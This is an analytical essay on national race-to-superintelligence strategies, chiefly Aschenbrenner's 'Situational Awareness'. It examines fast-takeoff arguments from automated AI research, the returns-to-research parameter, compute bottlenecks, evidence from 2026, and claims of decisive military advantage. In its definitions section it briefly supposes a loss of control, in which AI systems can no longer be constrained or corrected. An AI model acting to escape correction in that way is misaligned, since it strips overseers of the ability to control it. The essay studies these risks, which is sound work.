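# National projects to win the race to superintelligence: the bet on fast takeoff and tractable alignment

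## The strategy and the assumptions it rests on

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast that it would exist before the end of the decade and that the United States and China would race to build it. He argued that the United States must get there first, and needs a comfortable lead to do so safely. In his chapter on the contest with China, he argued that a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for caution, and that it would rush towards superintelligence for fear of what China might do with its own. If the lead were two years, the United States could slow down at the dangerous moments and later offer China a settlement that it would have little choice but to accept.

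A race-to-lead strategy is a plan for one country or alliance to reach superintelligence first and use its lead for security and safety. Aschenbrenner expects a national project, in which a government directs or closely controls AI development, to carry out this strategy. He compares the project with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Some people who wrote on the subject in 2024 wanted the lead without a national project.

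Before he joined OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner researched economic models in which growth depends on new ideas. He writes in the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment* that he spent a year at OpenAI working with the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He and several colleagues had a small AI model supervise a larger one, as an analogy for people supervising a machine smarter than they are, and found that this closed some of the gap between the two models but not all of it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. His essays, *Situational Awareness*, came out that June and run to 165 pages. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned that they rest on a lot of speculation, but found them a useful digest of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling one another. By then he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI and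 stood to gain if others came to share his view, which is a reason to check his numbers but doesn't show that they are wrong.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, including AI research. It could replace anyone who can do their whole job from a laptop, such as a bookkeeper, a translator or a programmer. Aschenbrenner's test, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, is whether a system could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He allows that robots may take longer and that society may choose to keep human doctors and lawyers for a while, but his argument depends only on AI being able to do the work of AI researchers.

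A superintelligent system would surpass people in physics, law, military planning and persuasion the way the best chess programs surpass them in chess. Those programs beat every human player, and grandmasters often have to study a winning move for some time before they can explain it.

Timelines, meaning how long it takes to reach AGI, are easy to confuse with takeoff speed. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes about a year or less and slow if it takes several years or more. A person can consistently expect AGI in 2045 followed by a fast takeoff, or AGI next year followed by a slow one.

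Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably do what its developers intend, including when they cannot check its work. A homeowner who goes abroad while builders work on her house has a similar problem, because she wants the wiring behind the plaster to be as sound as the paint she will see when she returns. Aschenbrenner treats this technical problem as separate from disputes over what values an AI system should have.

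Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain or correct what an AI system does. In the homeowner's case, the builders have changed the locks and the police will not come. Poor alignment need not lead to loss of control. If she can still dismiss the builders, she can have bad wiring fixed for some money and a few weeks' delay, and most failures of today's chatbots are similarly fixable.

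### The chain of assumptions

Aschenbrenner makes his argument over several long chapters. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest by a reader, lists the early steps in order, from AGI to military advantage. With the later ones added, there are eight steps.

1. AGI arrives soon. Aschenbrenner calls 2027 "strikingly plausible". He extends two trends, in the computing power that goes into training and in the efficiency of algorithms, each of which grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is roughly a tripling.) To these he adds the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work unsupervised for weeks.
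2. AI then automates AI research. The job happens on computers, so nobody has to wait for robots or laboratories. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* he estimates that the chips in service by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers.
3. Superintelligence follows within about a year, because the automated researchers get through a decade's worth of progress in that time.
4. Superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, a superiority that would let one state defeat any other, nuclear powers included.
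5. Rivals will race, and treaties will not hold. A government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see what it stands to win, and Situational Awareness dismisses the hope of an international safety treaty as "fanciful".
6. Alignment is solvable with effort. Developers now have people rate a model's behaviour and train the model towards what the raters like, which stops working once the raters cannot understand what they are rating. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to find a successor, with a great deal of help from AI systems.
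7. A lead buys the time to solve it. The country in front could delay for six months in the middle of the jump, or spend a large share of its computing power on alignment when it would otherwise have spent it on capability.
8. Only a government can run the last stage. In *IV. The Project* he predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, since no start-up can handle superintelligence.

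The claims that AI will automate AI research and that superintelligence will follow within a year are about takeoff. The 2027 date is about timelines, and it matters less to the strategy than its prominence in the essays suggests. Kannegieter (2024) objected that the case for AGI's imminence rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny, and Aschenbrenner himself says the error bars are large and that progress could stall if developers run out of training data. But if AGI came in 2035 and everything else held, the United States would face the same race eight years later, perhaps with a different lead, and the strategy would mainly need a new timetable.

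The speed of takeoff matters more, and Situational Awareness is more flexible about it than its one-year figure suggests. In its slower scenario, systems that work almost as well as an engineer, but with blind spots, make research one and a half to two times faster in 2026 or 2027. A year later, their successors automate more than 90 per cent of the work and triple the pace. Full automation and superintelligence follow in 2028 or 2029. Situational Awareness mainly expects the transition to superintelligence to take about a year, "or at most just a few years", and the upper end of that range is too slow to count as fast.

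The assumption that alignment is tractable contains two claims. Aschenbrenner is fairly confident about aligning the first systems able to do AI research, which would be somewhat superhuman, and he gives the current line of work a "pretty reasonable shot" at mostly succeeding. He is frightened about the vastly superhuman systems at the far end of takeoff, which people would have to align by relying on the earlier AI systems to do the research, under extreme time pressure. He still calls the whole problem solvable, and he worries more about new weapons, destructive wars and permanent dictatorship than about misalignment. In a footnote he grants that muddling through is, given the stakes, in some sense a terrible plan. "Tractable alignment" is a fair label for what he assumes, though he is much less confident about the later systems, and the strategy needs those aligned as much as the first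 ones.

The remaining four links lean on those about takeoff and alignment, each with some extra premise of its own.

Superintelligence would give a military advantage if new inventions could be turned into usable weapons quickly enough. This does not strictly require a fast takeoff, but a fast takeoff would shorten the lead needed. Situational Awareness holds that a lead of one to three years could be decisive in any case, and that a few months might be enough if takeoff is fast. The pessimism about treaties depends on this military claim. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, a country that signed a treaty and secretly cheated would gain too much for others to trust the agreement. Anyone who doubts that the advantage would be decisive therefore has much less reason to think agreement is hopeless.

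A lead helps with safety only if alignment is neither too easy nor too hard. If AI systems turned out well by default, the front-runner wouldn't need the extra time to make them safe. A two-year lead would also be far too short if alignment took twenty years of research. Aschenbrenner's strategy requires a problem of intermediate difficulty, where an extra year or two of work makes the difference. He mostly asserts that alignment is such a problem rather than showing it, and the later parts of the strategy depend heavily on that assertion.

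Only some of the arguments for a government project depend on a fast takeoff. Situational Awareness concedes that regulation "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly", but Aschenbrenner rejects it because he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and officials must act on ambiguous evidence. That argument would be much weaker in a slow takeoff, but his arguments about espionage and command would still apply. He thinks no private company can protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from a determined Chinese intelligence effort, and he says that security is in some sense reason enough for the project. He also argues that if superintelligence is a weapon, an elected government should control it rather than a company's chief executive.

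Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reduces the proposal to three dependencies: rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes, and AI that remains controllable. That is a good short list, and it leaves out only the failure of diplomacy, which would still need some argument even if all three held. (Two governments might each believe in the decisive weapon and for that very reason agree to inspect one another's data centres.)

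Eight independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, would all be true about one time in six. This calculation understates the odds for Aschenbrenner's plan, because several of his claims are likely to be true or false together and a national project could make sense even if one or two of them were weakened. Still, in his closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he presents the series as the single most likely scenario and says he has almost certainly got important parts of it wrong. The most likely scenario can still be unlikely, so a government that reorganised its AI industry around this one would want to know how the plan performs in the others.

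### Four versions from 2023 and 2024, and what each assumes

Aschenbrenner's version is partly a prediction. The main claim of Situational Awareness, which it presents as descriptive, is that the government will take charge once officials understand what is coming, whether people like it or not. He imagines the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily and working with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, rather than being nationalised outright. He also firmly recommends the project, calling it the only sane option in the same chapter and ruling out a pause in the closing one. He assumes that takeoff will last about a year and that hard work can solve alignment in the time a lead provides.

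*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply by someone who works at an AI start-up, disputes the prediction and argues that the atomic bomb is a poor model for most military technology, where keeping an advantage means controlling a whole industrial base and not just guarding a secret. The author asks which hard step in building AGI the United States could stop China from reproducing, and doubts that it is the software around the models, since a few engineers at the start-up built an effective version in months. If the answer is chips and data centres, keeping research secret would protect the American lead less than Aschenbrenner supposes.

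Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, forecast that control over advanced AI would centralise. This forecast alone depends very little on assumptions about speed or alignment. The cost of computing power, or alarm in Washington, could concentrate AI development in a few hands over one year or ten, whether or not anyone knew how to align the resulting systems. The forecast therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim that governments will step in, but not his hope that their intervention will make AI safe.

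In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024) lists its five subjects, which range from biology to work and meaning, and notes that Amodei thought some of the effects could begin as early as 2026. Amodei discusses the race under peace and governance, where he proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of advanced chips, stay ahead of its adversaries in powerful AI, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that join it. The coalition as a whole would hold the lead, and the plan does not require any government to merge or run the laboratories.

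Amodei and Aschenbrenner have similar timelines, but their views on the speed of progress after that are harder to compare. Amodei expects AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, with experiments, clinical trials and human institutions keeping it from going faster. His figure measures how quickly discoveries follow once powerful AI exists, which is different from the speed of a one-year takeoff. Aschenbrenner's own figure for this, a century of technical progress in less than a decade, is nearly the same. The entente does not need a sudden jump, because a coalition could build up its advantage over several years, so long as export controls and investment kept it ahead.

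Unlike Aschenbrenner, who at least sets out a plan for alignment, Amodei assumes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that alignment has succeeded. He later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay pictured a civilisation that had come through to adulthood, "where the risks had been addressed". Assuming this is reasonable in an essay about what AI could do for medicine, but it is a weaker basis for a strategy in which several countries hurry, since hurrying may itself affect whether anyone addresses the risks.

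Critics object to the entente on two grounds. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, traces the word to Amodei and to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, and says that others privately call the same idea "hegemony". He argues that the strategy works against the national security interests of the United States itself, whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. Current Affairs disputes the premise that democracies can be trusted with the technology, and accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an American military whose leadership the magazine distrusts. Perfect alignment would not answer this second objection, because a system that reliably does what its owners want would still do harm if their aims were bad.

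The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, brought the idea into official policy debate in Washington. Its annual report of 19 November 2024 contained 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners stressed partnership between government and companies but gave no specific investment strategies, according to a news report reproduced in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*. One commenter there blamed Aschenbrenner, saying that many important people had read him. The proposal clearly resembles his, but a forum comment is weak evidence that he influenced the commission.

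The Commission's definition of AGI is more demanding than Aschenbrenner's. MeriTalk quotes it as covering systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that beats the best human at everything is already close to superintelligence, so the definition combines the start and end of takeoff into one event. The recommendation therefore assumes only that being first is very valuable, and takes no position on how long takeoff lasts. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended it by saying that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This claim is much weaker than a claim of decisive military advantage and has better historical support, but it also applies to earlier technologies such as the steam engine and would not by itself justify a crash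 programme.

Alignment is not part of the recommendation. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead largely so that it can use some of that lead to work on safety, but the commissioners give no such reason for wanting the capability early. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist who covers the AI industry complained that they were calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The proposal nevertheless fit the political climate in Washington. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration meant to regulate the AI industry much.

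## How automated AI research could produce a sudden jump

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast of a fast takeoff on the same two trends as his 2027 date, the growth of computing power and of algorithmic efficiency, each about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power to train a model to a given standard. Multiplying computing power by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which at these rates grows about tenfold a year. He estimates that effective compute grew by about five OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he compared the resulting improvement to a preschooler's growth into a smart high-school student.

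The sudden jump would come from better algorithms alone, because they can run on chips that a company already has, while new chips need factories and power stations. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress, or five orders of magnitude, in a year. The systems at the end of that year would then be as far above AGI as GPT-4 was above GPT-2.

His starting rate holds up reasonably well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 0.4 OOMs a year. His rate is roughly a tripling each year, while the other estimates they collect range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to ten times a year, for everything developers do to improve a model. This range is wide enough to matter later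 in the argument.

### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner derived the 100 million from the cost of renting chips and the price of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. He supposed that by 2027 AI developers would have tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each renting for about a dollar an hour. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. At that rate, the chips together would produce around a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, this equals the output of nearly 200 million people working day and night. He sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of about 100 million people.

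A company could also run fewer AI researchers at higher speed. Situational Awareness estimates that the same chips could run about a million of them at 100 times human speed, so each would do a year's work in a few days. The company wouldn't have to train them one by one, because it could teach one and copy it.

The argument assumes that a machine's token is worth as much as a person's, which is doubtful. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), warn that the first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. The same discount would cut Aschenbrenner's 100 million to tens of thousands, still far more than the few hundred researchers he counts at a leading laboratory. Each copy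 would also become cheaper to run as the algorithms improved. His argument therefore survives a thousandfold error, but with a much smaller margin.

He also assumes that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster, which he calls conservative. If pace rises as some power of effort, a power of one-sixth is enough to produce that speedup. Someone who accepts his headcount but doubts the speedup therefore has to explain why even a tenfold gain is too much to expect. The serious objections do so by pointing to something that more researchers cannot supply.

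### The feedback loop

Adding a million researchers gives a one-time boost. Progress after that depends on whether better software speeds up the search for still better software. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion might not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

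Eth and Davidson show the two forces at work in a toy model that starts with one AGI writing one research paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two AGIs need three months for the six and four AGIs need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start. Real software would reach physical limits first, though nobody knows how far away those are.

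Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose the level of software grows as cumulative effort to the power r, and AI systems do all the research, so that effort per month is proportional to the level of software. Each doubling of software then requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one, but twice as many AI researchers are available to supply it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so the doublings speed up if r is greater than 1 and slow down if it is less than 1.

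Five OOMs is about 16.6 doublings, which allows a check on the one-year claim:

| r | Successive doublings if the first takes 6 months | Time to gain five OOMs from that start | First doubling needed to gain five OOMs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 months | about 200 years | about 22 hours |
| 1.0 | 6, 6, 6 months | 8.3 years | 22 days |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8 months | 2.4 years | 11 weeks |

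Even a strongly self-reinforcing loop is not fast if progress starts at roughly today's rate. If r is 1.5, the five orders of magnitude should still take more than two years, unless automation first makes progress much faster.

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up is that jump. Half an OOM a year means a doubling about every seven months, and ten times faster is a doubling every 22 days. If r is 1, this pace holds and produces exactly his five OOMs in a year. If r is 1.5, the five OOMs take about three and a half months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the year produces just under two OOMs. That counts as a fizzle, but it is still about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year. Aschenbrenner compares this to a country raising its spending on science from 1 to 20 per cent of GDP, which would not lift its growth rate for ever but would speed up growth for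 decades.

The value of r matters a great deal, but the published estimates are shaky. Most come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also reports Epoch's central estimates for computer chess (0.8), reinforcement learning (1.6), linear programming (1.1) and programs that solve logical satisfiability problems (3.5). Most of these estimates are above 1, and Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is plausible. But Epoch used the number of researchers in a field as a proxy for research effort, and in vision it measured the cost of training a system, whereas the toy model depends on the cost of running one. Epoch's researchers say in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that frequent data on software research are rare. Ho and Whitfill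 (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, added language models to the comparison and found estimates both above and below 1, with very large uncertainty.

Aschenbrenner's rough estimate of r is higher, at about 2. He reckons that algorithms improved a hundredfold over four years while a leading laboratory's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar rate of algorithmic progress but get about 1, because they use a higher growth rate for research effort. According to the estimates they use, staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, faster than Aschenbrenner supposed. They also count the chips that researchers use for experiments as part of research effort, and the supply of those has roughly tripled each year. Aschenbrenner counts only people, so he may attribute to them some progress that came from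 the additional chips. If so, adding many researchers without adding chips would achieve less than his figure implies.

### Experiments need chips

Aschenbrenner agrees that computing power for experiments is the most important bottleneck. A large number of automated researchers could waste fewer experiments on mistakes and choose better ones to run, but they would still have to test their ideas on much the same stock of chips as the people they replaced.

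He answers that automated researchers would use the same computing power ten times as effectively. Researchers mostly test ideas on small models and extrapolate, and training the original Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, took eight chips and a few days. By 2027 or so, he writes, a single training cluster could run 100,000 experiments a year at the scale of GPT-4. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding simple bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Only the top of that range reaches the tenfold gain he needs, so he also relies on automated researchers developing a better sense than people have of which experiments will work, and on every gain in efficiency freeing computing power for more experiments.

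Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury countered that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies, because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that until recently most of them did not work on language models, and that those who did could not see the companies' unpublished methods. These are good reasons to think academics are a poor comparison for automated researchers, but they don't show that automated researchers could make progress despite a shortage of chips. Aschenbrenner also says that Google DeepMind had more chips than OpenAI without pulling ahead, but this example rests on rumour.

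Later evidence has somewhat strengthened the objection. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI put about 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs, so the company evidently valued experiments highly. They also cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training has been slower for small models, at 1.5 times a year, than for the largest, at 2.5 times. This weakens the reply that researchers can do most of their work on small models.

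In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues take the idea to its extreme. Let A stand for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute, and let capability equal T times the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability while A is below T. Once A passes T, capability stays at T squared until the developer gets more chips. Nobody claims that AI behaves exactly like this, but a milder version would stop a software jump short of the five OOMs.

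A company could measure how far thinking can replace experiments. Two economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate this from changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and chips, which would be expensive. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

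In practice, the number of chips would grow, because more capable AI earns more money to buy them. Eth and Davidson say this makes an explosion more likely. But this loop can run only as fast as data centres are built, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

A developer must also eventually train the improved system, which takes months for a large model. Aschenbrenner suggests doing only a handful of big training runs during the year, or using one of the five orders of magnitude to finish a run in days. He finds the first option rather frightening, because each new model would be much more capable than the last.

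### Work that resists automation

If a project takes ten hours and AI eliminates seven of them, the remaining three hours limit the speed-up to a little over threefold. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to eliminate nine of the ten hours. Aschenbrenner accepts this arithmetic, and in his slower scenario, systems that automate more than 90 per cent of AI research only triple its pace. But he argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate fully. AI researchers read papers, propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results, and some of the field's biggest advances were simple tricks. He expects the last 10 per cent of the work to delay full automation by a year or two. By then, the systems would be well beyond human level at the parts that were easy to automate.

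Automating the easy parts of AI research may also produce only a brief burst of progress. Suppose that training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI systems learn to cut the second stage's use to almost nothing while people are still working on the first. Overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as when making code run faster. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold, however many agents work on it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and cites several prominent researchers who think that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit.

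Even a sustained acceleration might be narrow. AI systems could become extraordinarily good at improving algorithms, coding and mathematics without improving as fast at work where results are slow or hard to judge. Much of what a government would want from superintelligence, including new weapons that work outside a simulation, depends on such work. Aschenbrenner expects the narrow systems to remove their remaining limitations quickly. They could do so by, for instance, discovering how to make a model learn from very few examples, but this is an additional assumption in the argument for a sudden jump.

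Data may be another bottleneck, though Aschenbrenner does not list it as one in this part of Situational Awareness. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most so-called algorithmic progress is really better data. If he is right, a sudden jump depends on whether AI systems can produce good training data for themselves. Filtering existing internet text seems to offer only a one-time gain, but AI systems might help design an endless supply of practice problems.

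The objection that five more orders of magnitude of algorithmic efficiency may be physically impossible seems weaker. Aschenbrenner concedes that 25 would be impossible, since that would mean training GPT-4 with about ten arithmetic operations. But five is only another decade of progress at the usual rate, and people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that language models need, so much better algorithms must be possible in principle.

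### The evidence from 2026

By 2026 researchers could start to look for the loop in practice. Nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked whether the loop was already strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even with no growth in staff or chips. They multiply r by the increase in capability that comes from better algorithms and by the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

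They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale for ranking models. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, that doubling would also have to double research effort, so each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet found any clear benefit from AI to engineers. Anthropic later surveyed its own engineers about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and they reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that comes to about 9 per cent each. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated, and people's work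 is only one input to research, so the true figure may be lower. But it is an average over the whole period, and the most recent points have probably helped more than the early ones.

The economists conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be strengthening. That conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, which they assume is threefold a year. Their literature review includes an estimate of tenfold a year by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Using that estimate in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, below the observed 9 per cent. The rate of 2.5 times a year that Gundlach found for the largest models raises it to about 18. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

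Other measurements of the work itself point in the same direction but vary in quality. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from pasting in snippets of chatbot code to handing whole files over to agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from the essay. Anthropic engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Merging more code does not necessarily mean making more progress, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the second result is interesting because it concerns judgement, which people often expect to be the hardest part of research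 to automate.

Recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to work on well-defined optimisation problems, but they do badly at complex debugging. Open-ended research is harder to score. In one study, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution.

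Spending has risen much faster than any of these measures. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily use of such agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably would not use the agents this much if they did not help. But spending measures effort, and if the pace of discovery does not rise along with it, the returns to research are falling.

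*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop of AI improving AI with a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic. In this model, when the number is above 1, each small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The number can pass 1 while progress still looks ordinary, so it would be a mistake to wait for a visible surge before taking the loop seriously. Progress can also be fast with the number below 1 if the money and chips come from outside the loop, so a steep line on a chart does not prove that an intelligence explosion is under way.

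### How likely is a year?

The gains that technical workers reported to METR in early 2026 are close to the first stage of Aschenbrenner's slower scenario. This comparison assumes that the self-reports are accurate and that faster workers mean faster research.

The further claim that five OOMs could come in a single year is much less secure. It requires algorithmic progress to become roughly ten times faster on a nearly fixed stock of chips, and returns not to diminish too much before all five OOMs are complete. No published measurement shows a speedup close to tenfold, and estimates of r are too uncertain to establish that returns would hold up for long enough. If r is as low as 0.7, an initial tenfold speedup yields two OOMs in the first year, and the other three take far longer.

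Forecasters leaned the same way before most of this evidence was available. In a small METR study from August 2025, experts were asked how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. Their median answer was 20 per cent, and that of forecasters with strong track records was 8 per cent. Effective compute already grows by about one OOM a year, so even a tripled rate would be about three, while Aschenbrenner expects at least five in a single year. In May 2026, by contrast, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Such a system might still take as long to do this as people do.

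A takeoff of a year or less therefore looks possible, but several years of accelerating progress fit the evidence better. Aschenbrenner considered the faster takeoff the most likely outcome. It is still too likely for a government to ignore, and its probability would rise sharply if a company showed that its automated researchers could make discoveries ten times faster without more chips.

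## Military advantage and how rivals would respond

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in military technology was in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. Yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. Situational Awareness puts the coalition's losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust storms.

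He forecasts that AI will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years puts the front-runner 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, as in the Gulf War. A one-year lead puts it about ten years ahead, and a six-month lead about five. The Gulf War comparison therefore fits the upper end of his range of leads much better than the lower end.

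The coalition had also built its weapons, trained crews to use them and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. A country with 20 years' worth of new designs on a server has done none of this. Aschenbrenner expects robots to turn such designs into weapons quickly. Factories would build more factories, the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, and the leader could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He admits that nobody knows how much friction would slow this down, but expects older militaries to be hopelessly outclassed within years. A rival only a few months behind would be building its own robot factories for most of that time.

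His claim that "mere months" could be decisive therefore needs a different mechanism. During a fast takeoff, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and he suggests that the superhuman systems might be decisive even before they were widely deployed. They could shut down a rival's forces by hacking, direct small drone swarms that threaten its leaders with instant death, or design new biological weapons. Hacking needs the least new hardware, so it is the best candidate for a sudden advantage. But the attacker would be risking its survival on a cyberattack it could never fully rehearse against the real target.

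### Nuclear weapons and slow adoption

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but a nuclear power can lose every battle and still destroy its enemy's cities. An advantage over such a rival is decisive only if it also removes the threat of retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence would do this. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and launchers that move by road, mouse-sized drones could sabotage warheads, and factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He expects the winner to disarm its rival without suffering significant casualties.

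That is a demanding standard. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when the defenders stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the same success rate would have let three through. States put missiles on submarines because a first strike would have to destroy every submarine. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten, if the outcomes are independent. The outcomes may well be correlated, since a sensor that could detect submarines anywhere in the ocean would expose the whole fleet. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think that rivals could probably harden their nuclear forces enough to keep a credible second strike even while behind in AI. The rivals would have capable AI of their own to help. Disarming a nuclear power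 looks conceivable with a long lead and a large industrial base, but much less plausible with a lead of a few months.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead that a general-purpose technology such as electricity shifts power between states most when it has spread through a whole economy, which takes a long time, and that a country can gain more by adopting it widely than by having it first. Factories, for instance, got much of the benefit of electric motors only after their owners had rearranged the machines to suit the motors. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on an article by Ding and Allan Dafoe to argue that if AI spreads gradually, other states could keep rough military parity without being at the frontier.

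Aschenbrenner could reply that people had to reorganize factories to use electricity, whereas superintelligent systems could do much of the work of adoption themselves, including redesigning weapons, production lines and training manuals. But they could not make a navy trust a new system with its submarines. Such institutional delays make Ding's account hard to dismiss for anything that people have to build, buy or learn to use. It applies less to cyberattacks, which don't require economy-wide adoption.

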